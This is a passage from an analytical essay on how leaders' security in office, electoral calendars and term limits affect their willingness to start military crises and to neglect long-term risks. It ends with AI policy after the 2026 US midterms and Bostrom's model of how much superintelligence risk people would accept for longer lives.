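Leaders seldom start crises, so all of these estimates rest on few events. The fit statistics in *Peace through Insecurity* imply that leaders started a crisis in about 3.5 per cent of the years studied, or roughly 270 of 7,776 observations. (The chance for a typical leader is lower because a minority in dangerous positions account for many of the crises.) Crises started by leaders who faced a serious threat of a coup must be much rarer.

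In the online appendices to their 2011 book, Chiozza and Goemans prepared five versions of the data to allow for missing economic figures, and re-estimated the model on a thousand random samples from each. In one version, the effect of forcible removal on the crisis score is 0.38, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 1.43. At the bottom of that range, raising the risk of forcible removal from 10 to 30 per cent would take the mixed-regime leader from 8.1 per cent to only 8.4. At the top, it would take him to 38 per cent. The data support an increase, but its size is very uncertain.

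The estimate of the restraining effect of regular removal is much more precise. Its interval in the same version runs from −2.77 to −1.75, and even the weaker figure would leave the parliamentary leader with almost no chance of starting a crisis. That precision is partly misleading, since Begin's airstrike shows that such leaders do sometimes attack. The interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

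Another weakness is that researchers estimate a leader's risk of losing power from facts such as growth and time in office, whereas the leader acts on what he believes. A dictator may know of a plot that left no trace in the data, or may wrongly think his generals are loyal. Statistical corrections widen the margins of error to account for the uncertainty in these estimates, but they can't show what the leader believed.

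The assumptions used to separate cause from effect are also open to challenge. In 2003 Chiozza and Goemans knew of no theory in which a leader's age would affect whether he started a conflict. Horowitz and colleagues proposed one two years later, and the close-election results suggest that electing an older candidate reduces conflict. In the 2003 data, older leaders were more likely to lose office and slightly less likely to start crises. In the model, the lower rate of crises results from the higher risk of losing office. If older leaders start fewer crises because they are calmer or more experienced, the estimated effect of insecurity includes some of the effect of these traits. Age is only one of several facts the method relies on, so this problem alone would not overturn the result.

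The assumption about conflict outcomes matters more. Many crises end in the year they begin, so a recorded victory or defeat is often a consequence of the crisis the model is meant to explain. When Chiozza and Goemans dropped the assumption that outcomes don't affect crisis initiation, the effect of insecurity remained statistically clear but fell by half, from −0.330 to −0.165. If everything else in the model stayed the same, secure leaders would be about 1.8 times as likely as insecure ones to start a crisis, instead of three times.

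### Adjusting the estimate for a particular leader

An analyst who has used a country's situation to estimate the odds that it will start a military crisis can multiply those odds by the figures below to adjust for the leader's hold on power. The multipliers are relative to a leader in the same kind of regime with an ordinary risk of losing power. They are judgements, set closer to no effect than the published estimates to allow for the problems above.

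| Leader's position | Multiply the odds by |
| --- | --- |
| High risk of regular removal, with a safe retirement likely | 0.7 |
| High risk of forcible removal, with punishment likely | 1.3 |
| Long-established autocrat with no visible threat | 1.2 |

The adjustment raises a 5 per cent estimate for a ruler who fears a coup to about 6.4 per cent. The 2011 figures alone would justify multiplying the odds by about 1.8, but the lower end of their range would justify almost no change. If an analyst has already worked out how success or failure would affect the leader's survival, applying the multiplier as well would count the same fear twice.

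The kind of removal a leader faces is sometimes harder to determine than its likelihood. A president who has jailed opponents and enriched his family may face an election that looks regular, yet expect prosecution if he loses. His position is closer to the second row than the first. Conversely, a general who has negotiated an amnesty and a comfortable exile has less reason to gamble than his weak position suggests. An analyst should find out whether an insecure leader has somewhere safe to go before concluding that he is dangerous.

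## Elections, term limits and the decision to use force

Most leaders of established democracies can expect a safe retirement, so for them losing power usually means losing an election. An analyst therefore needs to know when the next election is due and whether the leader can stand in it. Under a fixed calendar like that of the United States, almost all of a president's risk of being removed falls on one day every four years. In many parliamentary systems the government can fall or call an early vote, which spreads the risk across the term. A binding term limit keeps the leader off the ballot, though some limits only require a former president to sit out a term before standing again.

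The timing of a war relative to an election matters because voters can judge only what has happened by polling day, and they give most weight to recent events. Suppose a war would bring heavy casualties for a year and then victory. If a president starts it three years before an election, voters will know about the victory and may have partly forgotten the casualties. If he starts it six months before, they will have seen only the casualties, so a president who wants both the war and a second term has a reason to start early.

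### Wars early and late in the electoral cycle

Democracies have behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. In *Election Cycles and War*, Gaubatz (1991) found that over the previous 200 years, democracies tended to get into more wars early in the electoral cycle than late in it.

The pattern held even when a non-democracy started the war, which is harder to explain by a democratic leader's fear of voters. The leader might avoid a war before an election by making concessions or ignoring a provocation, but the enemy might also prefer to wait and see who wins. Gaubatz warned that the pattern was not enough to draw firm conclusions about what democratic governments and their publics want.

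Parliamentary systems offer another test, because their governments often don't know exactly when the next election will be. *Flexible Election Timing and International Conflict* estimates the probability of an election in 17 parliamentary democracies from the 1950s to 2001, using facts such as whether the government had a majority. Governments were less likely to start hostile disputes when an election was more likely. This fits the earlier evidence that the risk of removal by regular means restrains leaders.

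Several studies of the United States suggest the opposite. The economists Hess and Orphanides studied the years 1953 to 1988. They found that the yearly chance of war rose from about 30 per cent to about 60 per cent when the economy was in recession and the president could still stand again (reported in Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, *War and the Reelection Motive*, 2013). Their definition of recession was very loose, since it included any year that followed one of below-average growth. The United States may also be unusual, because it is strong enough to use force in many places at little risk to itself.

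### How a last term could remove the restraint

Fear of voters can restrain a leader only while voters can still punish him. Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2015) model this idea in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace*. In each term of office, two countries decide whether to attack each other. A surprise attack seizes some of the other country's wealth, but from the next term on the victim fights back, and both countries suffer losses in a war that neither can win. Each leader bears only part of these losses but also values being in office.

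Suppose an attack brings in 30 and each term of war costs the country 20, of which the leader feels 10. If he attacks, he gains 30 − 10 = 20 now and loses 10 in every later term. Let δ be the weight he gives to each term relative to the one before. A leader in his last term keeps the peace if

20 ≤ 10 × δ / (1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 0.67. Now suppose he can stand again without limit, office is worth 20 a term to him, and voters always re-elect leaders who keep the peace and dismiss those who attack. Attacking now costs him 30 in every later term, so a δ of 0.4 is enough.

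| Who decides | Lowest δ at which peace lasts |
| --- | --- |
| The country as a whole | 0.33 |
| Leader who can always stand again | 0.40 |
| Leader in the first of two terms | 0.50 |
| Leader in a last term, or an autocrat | 0.67 |

In the model, a leader with a discount factor (δ) of 0.6 would keep the peace in his first term and attack in his second, because he no longer has an office to lose. He is equally patient in both terms and continues to care about the country's fortunes after leaving office. An equally patient country would want peace throughout.

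The model also explains why democracies fight autocracies more often than they fight each other. Peace requires restraint on both sides, so one leader who is free to attack can end it. The model's weakest assumptions are that voters punish every attack, including profitable ones, and that autocrats never lose power.

Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2014), in *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability*, tested the idea with data on 177 countries from 1816 to 2001. The table gives the chance, estimated from their data, that two countries would have a militarized dispute in a given year.

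| Pair of countries | Yearly chance of a dispute |
| --- | --- |
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in the first of two terms | 0.24% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in a last term | 0.53% |
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |
| A democracy and an autocracy | 0.63% |

At these rates, two democracies without term limits would have a dispute about once in 600 years, and a pair with a last-term leader about once in 190. But most democracies without term limits are parliamentary, and they differ from presidential ones in many other ways. The comparison between first and last terms is more convincing because the countries have similar rules. However, the data do not show which side began a dispute, so last-term leaders might have more disputes because other governments challenge them.

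### Who starts disputes in a final term

Zeigler and colleagues recorded which side started each dispute. They left out democracies without term limits, to compare final-term leaders with others who would eventually face the same rule. Their data cover 48 democracies from 1976 to 2000. On average, the chance of starting a dispute with a particular country in a given year was about 1 per cent. It was 0.6 percentage points higher for leaders in a final term, an increase of more than half.

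That estimate is based on roughly 70 disputes, and its 95 per cent range just includes no effect. A second statistical method, which allows for lasting differences between pairs of countries, put the odds of starting a dispute at 1.6 times as high in a final term, with a range from 1.2 to 2.1, which excludes no effect.

The result depended on the state of the economy. The table shows the odds of starting a dispute implied by the main model, relative to those for a leader who can run for re-election and isn't facing a recession.

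| Leader | No recession | Recession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can stand again | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| In a final term | 3.4 | 2.9 |

A recession doubled the odds of a dispute for leaders who still had to face voters, but made no clear difference for those who did not. This is consistent with some leaders starting disputes to distract voters from a weak economy. Zeigler and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that final-term leaders are more willing to fight but find it harder to pay for a war during a recession. Their main measure counts any year with output below its long-term trend as a recession, but a stricter measure that required the economy to shrink gave similar results.

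These disputes may not have been large gambles. A president who will not face voters again can make a threat and back down without much political damage, so some of the extra disputes may have been low-risk attempts to see what a rival would concede. But according to Conconi and colleagues, Kyle Haynes found that in disputes started by presidential democracies since the Second World War, threats by final-term presidents were less effective. The governments they threatened doubted their resolve and were more likely to resist.

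### The case for restraint in a final term

The strongest evidence against the idea that final terms are dangerous comes from Carter and Nordstrom (2017), *Term Limits, Leader Preferences, and Interstate Conflict*. They recorded term limits for each leader in each year and found that final-term leaders were on average less likely to start conflicts than leaders who could run again. The difference appeared among doves but not hawks.

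A final term may affect doves and hawks differently because a leader who no longer needs votes can follow his own views. A dove who threatened a rival in his first term to avoid looking weak can stop doing so in his second, while a hawk has no such reason to become more peaceful. A final term still leaves room for both force and conciliation. In his second term, Ronald Reagan bombed Libya in 1986 and signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles.

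The two studies may disagree partly because they recorded term limits differently. Zeigler and colleagues coded each country once a year, so their data could attribute a new president's dispute to the final-term leader he replaced earlier that year. Nobody has shown that such errors explain the disagreement, and each result could also depend on the countries and years studied.

Leaders in their final term also still have reason to care how their party does in elections. A president who loses his majority in the legislature will struggle to pass laws or fund a war, and most presidents want an ally to succeed them. Some scholars argue that term limits should make little difference because constant polling has turned the presidency into a kind of permanent referendum. Zeigler and colleagues disagree because they found a difference, but they accept that party loyalty and concern for a legacy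 could alter their result.

Weak bargaining power abroad can also restrain a president. In 2008, with only months left in office, George W. Bush was negotiating an agreement on the future of American troops in Iraq. According to *War on the Ballot Review*, the coming election left him with little power over the Iraqi negotiators. A final-term president may have to offer more to get a settlement, and if he makes threats, his opponent may prefer to wait for his successor.

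### How American presidents have timed their decisions

Records of private discussions can sometimes show what a leader was thinking, which counts of disputes can't. Payne (2023), in *War on the Ballot*, uses archives and interviews to study presidents' decisions in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Payne compares what each president thought was best for the war with what he thought was safest with voters. A president who wants to escalate but expects voters to object usually delays until after the election. If he can't delay, he chooses a smaller or less visible escalation. A president who thinks voters want more force than he does may escalate further than he thinks wise.

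Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq is a clear case of delay. By the spring of 2006 Iraq was descending into civil war, and Bush told his national security adviser that the strategy was not working. He had already won his last presidential election, but the midterm elections for Congress were due in November. In a June poll only 6 per cent of Americans favoured more troops, and senior Republicans were pleading with him to bring some home.

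Bush later wrote that he had "decided to wait until after the elections" before announcing any change. A formal review began that November, and in January 2007 he announced the "surge", which sent almost 30,000 more troops. In the Modern War Institute's *How Domestic Politics Affects Military Strategy*, Payne estimates that electoral concerns delayed the decision by at least six months. Violence fell after the surge, so more people may have died because of the delay.

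Bush gave a more creditable reason for waiting. *Article Review 146* (Fordham, 2020) reports that he wrote that he had not wanted Americans to think he was making national security decisions for political reasons. On either account, the election date determined when he acted, even though he was not on the ballot.

Fordham adds that the surge resembles gambling for resurrection. Bush could not run again in 2008, but he surely cared whether his party suffered a disastrous defeat, and a risky escalation offered a better chance of avoiding one than admitting failure did. This interpretation is hard to test because Bush also believed the war required more troops.

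Elections can delay withdrawal as well as escalation. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* recounts that in 1971 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, advised Richard Nixon to postpone ending the Vietnam War so that any bad results would come too late to affect the 1972 election. Voters may punish a president for a defeat as well as for casualties, so a president may keep a war going until the election at a level that avoids defeat but offers little hope of victory.

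Barack Obama had promised in his 2008 campaign to end the war in Iraq, and both that promise and the 2012 election pushed him towards leaving. As the election approached, the White House kept reducing the military's proposals for a force to stay behind, and he withdrew all the troops in 2011.

These cases suggest that elections may change the timing of conflicts more than their number. Suppose conflicts would otherwise fall evenly across a four-year cycle, but leaders put off half of those due in an election year until the year after. The year after the election would have three times as many conflicts as the election year, but the total would be the same. Gaubatz thought it plausible that elections even make war more likely or more severe in the long run. An analyst who sees few conflicts in an election year should therefore check whether the leader has abandoned the gamble or only postponed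 it.

### When a new party takes office

Many leaders early in the electoral cycle are also new to office, which could also explain the extra wars at that stage. In *Is There a War Party?*, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2019) compared presidential elections that the challenger's party barely won with those it barely lost. Countries became much more likely to start militarized disputes when the challenger's party won, particularly in the new leader's first year. Electing a right-wing candidate also made countries more aggressive.

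Growing danger is unlikely to explain the result, as in the close-election study of age, but the comparison can't separate the effects of a new party's policies from those of its leader's inexperience. It also covers only close presidential elections.

A term limit guarantees a new leader and often brings in a new party. If a change of party raises the risk of a dispute more than a final term does, the year after the president leaves could be more dangerous than his last year in office. A final-term leader's record should also not be compared only with his own first term, when being new to the job may have raised the risk.

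### A checklist for the electoral calendar

Because the main studies disagree, a final term alone justifies little or no change to the estimated odds of a military gamble. An analyst might multiply the odds by 1.2 for a leader with a hawkish record and by 0.9 for one with a dovish record. These figures are judgements. The multiplier of 0.7 suggested earlier for a high risk of regular removal does not apply, since a gamble can't change a final-term leader's departure date.

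Four questions help to apply the evidence to a particular leader:

1. **Can the leader stand again?** If so, fear of voters is usually a restraint, though a recession may weaken it. If not, the leader's own views matter more. The analyst should also check whether the leader is trying to abolish the limit, because a victory could help with that.
2. **How soon is the vote?** Leaders tend to put off unpopular escalations as an election approaches, and the risk may rise soon after it. Midterm and regional elections can matter too.
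3. **When will the gains and losses show?** A gamble is most attractive to a leader seeking votes if the gains will appear before polling day and the losses after it. An attack that brings quick success may therefore appeal even late in the cycle, while a long campaign will not.
4. **Does the party expect to answer for the result?** A final-term leader who wants an ally to win the next election still has a reason to fear voters. That reason is weaker if he has fallen out with his party or expects it to lose anyway.

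In December 2026, Donald Trump is at much the same point in the electoral cycle as George W. Bush was in December 2006. He is in his second term, can't be elected again, and has just passed the midterms. He has little electoral reason to delay a gamble for now, and if he cares who wins in November 2028, he has some reason to prefer one that would show results before then.

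## Elections and the neglect of long-term risks

A government can also gamble by doing nothing. If it puts off strengthening a flood wall, it saves money this year but leaves the people behind the wall in more danger for decades. This gamble most attracts leaders with a short horizon in office because the gain comes early and the loss comes late. An approaching election may make leaders more cautious about a war whose casualties voters will see, but it gives them little reason to pay for protection against a flood that may not come until they have retired.

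### How the calendar favours the present

The economist William Nordhaus gave the standard account of this bias in *The Political Business Cycle* (1975). He wrote about unemployment and inflation, but the reasoning applies to any policy whose benefits and costs arrive at different times. Nordhaus (1989) later traced the theory to the fact that "voters care about the economy while politicians care about power". It has four steps:

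1. A government can reduce unemployment for a while by spending more or making credit cheaper.
2. This also raises inflation, but slowly, because people take time to adjust the price rises they expect. The jobs therefore arrive before most of the inflation.
3. Voters judge the government by unemployment and inflation during its term, and the latest months count most because memories fade.
4. The government wants to win the next election, so it stimulates the economy shortly before the vote. Afterwards it lets unemployment rise to bring inflation back down.

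Suppose a stimulus gives voters a benefit of 10 in the year it happens and a loss of 15 the year after. They vote at the end of the fourth year and give each year half the weight of the next. A stimulus in the third year changes the government's score by 10 × 0.5 − 15 = −10. A stimulus in the fourth year adds 10, because the loss comes after the vote. By the following election, that loss will have only an eighth of its original weight, or about 2. The country loses 5 whichever year the stimulus happens, but the government gains at the next election only if it happens in the fourth.

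Nordhaus concluded that such a democracy would also choose more long-run inflation than is good for its citizens, and so would be biased against future generations.

Kenneth Rogoff's *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (1990) explains how the trick could keep working even after voters have seen it in several elections. In his model, voters aren't forgetful, but they can't directly observe how competent their government is, so they take spending they notice as a sign of competence. Even a capable government therefore has a reason to move money from slow investments to visible spending before an election. Rogoff's version fits the neglect of risk more closely, since prevention is among the least visible kinds of spending.

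### How large the cycles are

There is better evidence that governments manipulate budgets in election years than that they manipulate the economy as a whole. *The Political Business Cycle After 25 Years* (Drazen 2001) found explanations based on surprise inflation unconvincing and recommended that researchers concentrate on taxes and spending. *Political Budget Cycles* (Shi and Svensson 2006) estimated that government deficits rise by almost 1 per cent of national income in election years, and by more in developing countries.

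Much of that average comes from countries that have only recently started holding competitive elections. Brender and Drazen (2005) found that the first few elections after a transition to democracy accounted for the cycle, which disappeared in older democracies. Voters with experience of several elections and a press that reports on the budget may be less easily won over by pre-election spending. Akhmedov and Zhuravskaya (2004) found a similar pattern within Russia, where regional spending surged just before elections and fell soon afterwards. The surges were smaller in regions with freer media. They were also so short that yearly figures could easily have missed them.

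A meta-analysis by Mandon and Cazals (2019), which pooled the results of many studies, suggests that leaders do manipulate budgets to win re-election, but by less than the published estimates imply. An analyst should therefore not expect a spending spree before every election in an old democracy.

However, these results provide little evidence about neglected risks. A government that cancels a flood wall to pay for a popular tax cut leaves its deficit unchanged, so researchers have to look at what the money was for to detect that choice.

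### What American voters rewarded

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched county results in the US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county. Relief consisted mostly of direct payments after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood defences, training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. They compared each county with itself in other elections, so that its lasting party loyalties would not be mistaken for gratitude for the spending, and they also adjusted for national swings.

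Doubling disaster relief spending before an election raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point. Preparedness spending won the party no votes on average, and voters did not reward state governors for it either.

Healy and Malhotra nevertheless estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness reduced later damage by more than $7 in a single election cycle and by about $15 in total. Impatience alone can't explain why voters ignored a return of that size. Even someone who discounted the future at 11 per cent a year would value $7 saved eight years from now at about $3 today.

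The government's spending matched what voters rewarded. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, although it rose to $3.55 if one includes new grants to fire departments, most of which were meant to address terrorism. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the shift happened partly because critics had focused on the government's failure to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

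The $15 figure applies to small additions to a very small budget. In the more cautious of Healy and Malhotra's main estimates, 1 per cent more preparedness spending reduced damage by about 0.1 per cent. If that relationship held at any level of spending, the return on the last dollar would fall to a little over $1 once the budget was ten times as large. This rough extrapolation suggests that the government could have spent several times as much before an extra dollar returned less than $1.

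### Why rare catastrophes are the hardest case

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters don't reward prevention. People can see a relief payment but not a flood that never happened. The benefit may come years after the president who paid for it has left office. And when a flood wall holds, nobody can observe how much damage it prevented.

All of these problems are worse for rare disasters, because voters have no chance to learn what preparedness is worth when a catastrophe comes once a century. Voters in the study had many chances to learn this, since nearly every American county suffered some damage from natural events before each election.

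Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost the country 2,000. A programme costing 4 a year would halve that chance, saving 10 a year on average, so the country should pay for it. Over a four-year term, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe is 96 per cent without the programme and 98 per cent with it. Even if a catastrophe would certainly end the leader's career, the programme raises his chance of staying in office by only two percentage points. If the tax that pays for it would lower his chance of re-election by more than that, he is more likely to stay in office without the programme.

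A worse catastrophe would not change the leader's calculation, just as a worse defeat in war would not. If the catastrophe ended elections, voters could never punish the leader.

Voters can't learn much from a good record either. The chance of fifty years without a catastrophe is 61 per cent if the programme is useless and 78 per cent if it works. After fifty such years, a voter who began with no opinion either way should be only about 56 per cent confident that the programme works.

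President Gerald Ford faced this problem in 1976, when health officials feared that a new swine flu would cause a deadly epidemic. He launched a national vaccination campaign in an election year, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, but some people developed a paralysing illness that doctors linked to the vaccine, and the government stopped the campaign that December. The campaign may have been a sensible precaution given what Ford knew in March, but the public saw an expensive programme with side effects and no epidemic.

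### Young mayors in Italy and Brazil

Younger politicians will live to see more of the benefits of prevention, which might make them care more about it, but they also have more elections ahead of them. A politician's career horizon, meaning how long he can still hope to hold this office or a higher one, can conflict with his life horizon. A mayor of 35 may care about the state of his town in forty years and still put winning the next election first, because losing could end a career that might otherwise last decades. A mayor of 68 in his last job has less to gain from winning.

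Alesina, Troiano and Cassidy (2015), in *Old and Young Politicians*, studied more than 20,000 terms of Italian mayors between 1993 and 2010. Younger and older mayors spent about the same over a term, but younger ones were more likely to raise spending and obtain more money from higher levels of government just before an election. Mayors who did this were more likely to be re-elected.

Alesina and colleagues considered three explanations for why young mayors spent more just before elections. If young mayors were more energetic, they should have brought in more money every year. If they cared more about the distant future, they should have invested throughout the term. Only career ambition explains the timing. The extra spending was not necessarily wasteful, since a school roof repaired to win votes still keeps the rain out, but mayors timed it to the election.

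The result held when Alesina and colleagues looked only at close elections between candidates of different ages. As with national leaders, a close election doesn't isolate the effect of age. The older winners, for example, had less education and more political experience. The researchers therefore also calculated how far the result could move if the unobserved differences between candidates were as large as the observed ones, and it still held.

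Brazilian mayors seem at first to show the opposite. *Young Politicians and Long-Term Policy* (Dahis, de las Heras and Saavedra, 2023) examines close elections in the Amazon from 2004 to 2016, counting candidates as young if they were in the youngest fifth nationwide. It measures deforestation from satellite images, which mayors can't falsify. Municipalities cleared 0.76 per cent of their forest in an average year. Electing a young mayor reduced that by 0.56 percentage points, or about three quarters, with no clear loss of local income. Young mayors also spent more of the budget on education and left fewer debts for later.

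In a 2022 version of the study, Dahis and colleagues attributed these results to young mayors' longer time horizons. In the 2023 version, they favoured a different explanation, that the young mayors belonged to a generation that had learned more about climate change at school. If remaining years of life were the cause, a candidate of 50 who beat one of 60 should have protected the forest too, because he also had longer to live than his rival. But when they compared younger with older winners at all ages, they found no statistically significant effect.

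The table compares the three explanations with the two sets of results.

| Explanation | What younger mayors should do | Italy | Brazilian Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer career ahead | Spend more just before elections | Fits | Little sign of it |
| Longer life ahead | Favour the long term every year, and more so the younger they are | Does not fit | Fits only in part |
| Different generation | Hold different priorities, which they keep as they age | Not tested | Fits best |

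The Brazilian result may not hold elsewhere. *Impactos de prefeitos eleitos na governança ambiental* used the same kind of comparison in the state of Minas Gerais and found no significant environmental effect of electing a mayor aged 35 or under. Minas Gerais lies outside the Amazon and has much less forest to lose, so both results could be right.

Neither country offers good evidence that a longer life horizon makes politicians plan further ahead. The Italian evidence suggests that a longer career can make them focus more on the next election. But both studies cover mostly middle-aged mayors, so they can't show how a head of government aged 80 differs from one aged 60.

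### Voters who accept costs now

Democracies do sometimes make large investments in the future. In 1997 Canada's federal and provincial governments agreed to raise pension contributions from under 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003, mainly to protect people who would retire decades later. The federal government won re-election the same year. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), a study of this and other pension reforms, the political scientist Alan Jacobs argues that governments are more willing to impose the costs of such investments when they are fairly safe from electoral punishment, expect a clear long-term benefit, and work within institutions that prevent organized groups from shifting the cost onto others.

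Voters' reluctance may come more from distrust than from impatience. In survey experiments, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found that people supported a policy less when its benefits came later, largely because they doubted that the benefits would ever arrive. A government can reduce that doubt, for instance by putting the money in a fund that its successors can't easily spend on other things. In another study, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), people opposed preparedness because they had misconceptions about its advantages over relief, not because they lacked personal experience of disasters.

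In *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, Ogami (2024) reviewed the experimental and other empirical research and similarly concluded that short-termism depends on institutions and circumstances, and that voters often accept sacrifices now for later benefits.

The Amazon shows how a change of rules can alter what politicians do to win votes. Katovich and Moffette (2023) cite one study that found more deforestation in years with local elections. Another study they cite found that, after the federal government began publishing a blacklist of municipalities with high deforestation, deforestation fell when the mayor could stand for re-election. The blacklist made deforestation visible and harmful to the municipality during the mayor's term, so a mayor who wanted votes had a reason to prevent it.

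Freedom from elections doesn't reliably make rulers more far-sighted. At the turnover rates given earlier, a new leader can expect roughly four years in office in a democracy and about seventeen in a single-party state. Mao Tse-tung had such security when he launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. Local officials had reported imaginary harvests because telling the truth was dangerous, and a ruler without accurate information gains little from a long horizon.

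In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because a free press exposes hunger and voters punish governments that allow people to starve. He also observed that India, which has avoided famine since independence, has done much less about everyday malnutrition. The contrast resembles the one between relief and preparedness. Elections protect people much better against sudden, visible disasters that are easy to blame on the government than against harm that builds up unnoticed.

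### AI in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 offer an early test of whether voters will restrain a risky technology. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and the safety of children who use chatbots.

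Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters depend on how pollsters asked. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cite a poll in which people could name any issue, and fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as the most important one for their vote. But in an exit poll that Gage (2026) cites in *The AI Factions*, 56 per cent called them a crucial or major factor. The two figures are compatible because a voter can call many issues major but name only one as the most important.

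The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The low figures in the first poll support Hashim's view, although AI may have added to the worries about jobs, bills and corruption that decided votes.

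Voters restrained AI most directly through local ballot measures on data centres. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 of these measures. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, describes concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion, all of which people can see now and close to home. Warnings of catastrophe were a small part of the campaign, though they included a Montana advertisement in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI might cause human extinction.

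A restriction that voters support for one reason can also reduce a different risk. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. With less computing power, companies might develop advanced AI more slowly and have more time for safety work. But they could also build data centres elsewhere, and the bans don't require anyone to test AI models.

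A law on testing would address the danger more directly. Hashim expects Congress to pass one in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. As with other preventive measures, voters will not notice a disaster that the law averts. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the party's AI policies must affect how voters feel in their daily lives before the 2028 election, which favours lower electricity bills over safety tests.

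Testing has one political advantage over flood walls, in that the immediate cost falls on a few companies instead of on taxpayers. Those companies are also unpopular. Mills reports that voters in a post-election survey wanted Democrats to crack down on AI firms and data centres, among other industries such as health insurers and drug companies. A politician can therefore support testing without asking most voters to give up anything they would notice, and may not need voters to reward that support.

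The final decision may rest with a president whom voters can't remove. Donald Trump would have to sign the law, or two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override his veto. By WilmerHale's count, with a few races apparently undecided, an override would need every Democrat plus 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators. Hashim thinks the defeat has made Trump more likely to sign, but admits that nothing about him is certain.

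## Hopes of a much longer life

Requiring companies to test powerful AI models before release causes some delay. That delay may matter little personally to an old leader who expects only economic and military benefits from AI. It matters much more to him if he hopes AI will extend his own life. He would then have a motive much like gambling for resurrection, with his life at stake instead of his office.

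The prospect of a longer life can also make a leader more careful. If he expects ordinary medical research to give him another thirty years, he has more to lose in a catastrophe and more time to wait for safer AI. The hope of life extension therefore favours the gamble only to the extent that he thinks the medicine depends on taking it.

### How much risk a longer life could justify

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) people alive today would accept if they wanted to live as long as possible. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He counts only the interests of existing people.

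His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy if

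(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If success raised remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The general version of the formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life became 20 years longer and also twice as good, the limit would rise from 33 to 67 per cent.

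The table applies Bostrom's formulas to people with different numbers of years left to live. By the earlier estimates, an American man of 80 has about 8 years left, and a man of 74 or a politician of 80 has about 12.

| Years left without superintelligence | Limit if success brings 1,400 years | Same, discounted at 3% a year | Limit if success adds 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 95.7% | 34% | 25% |
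| 40 | 97.1% | 44% | 33% |
| 12 | 99.1% | 73% | 63% |
| 8 | 99.4% | 80% | 71% |

When the prize is 1,400 years and the person isn't impatient, age hardly matters, because even 60 years is little to lose by comparison. With only 20 years to gain, someone with 8 years left would accept more than twice the risk that someone with 40 left would. Impatience has a similar effect. Someone who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year values the 1,400 years at only about 33 years today, so the years already in hand count for much more. (The 3 per cent is for impatience alone, since the model counts the risk of death separately.)

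These limits also assume that people maximize their expected years of life. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore adds a version in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, using a degree of risk aversion typical of health economics studies. For a gain of 20 years, this lowers the limit from 33 to 26 per cent for someone with 40 years left, and from 71 to 60 per cent for someone with 8.

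### Why age matters most for delay

In practice, a government can launch later, after more safety work. Waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but some people will die before the medicine arrives. Bostrom's timing model assumes that a person's yearly death rate stays constant until launch and that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining catastrophe risk each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

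p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. For a reduction of 10 per cent a year, *r* is 0.105. A person with 40 years left has a death rate of 1/40, or 0.025, so p* is about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it takes 9.4 years to fall that far.

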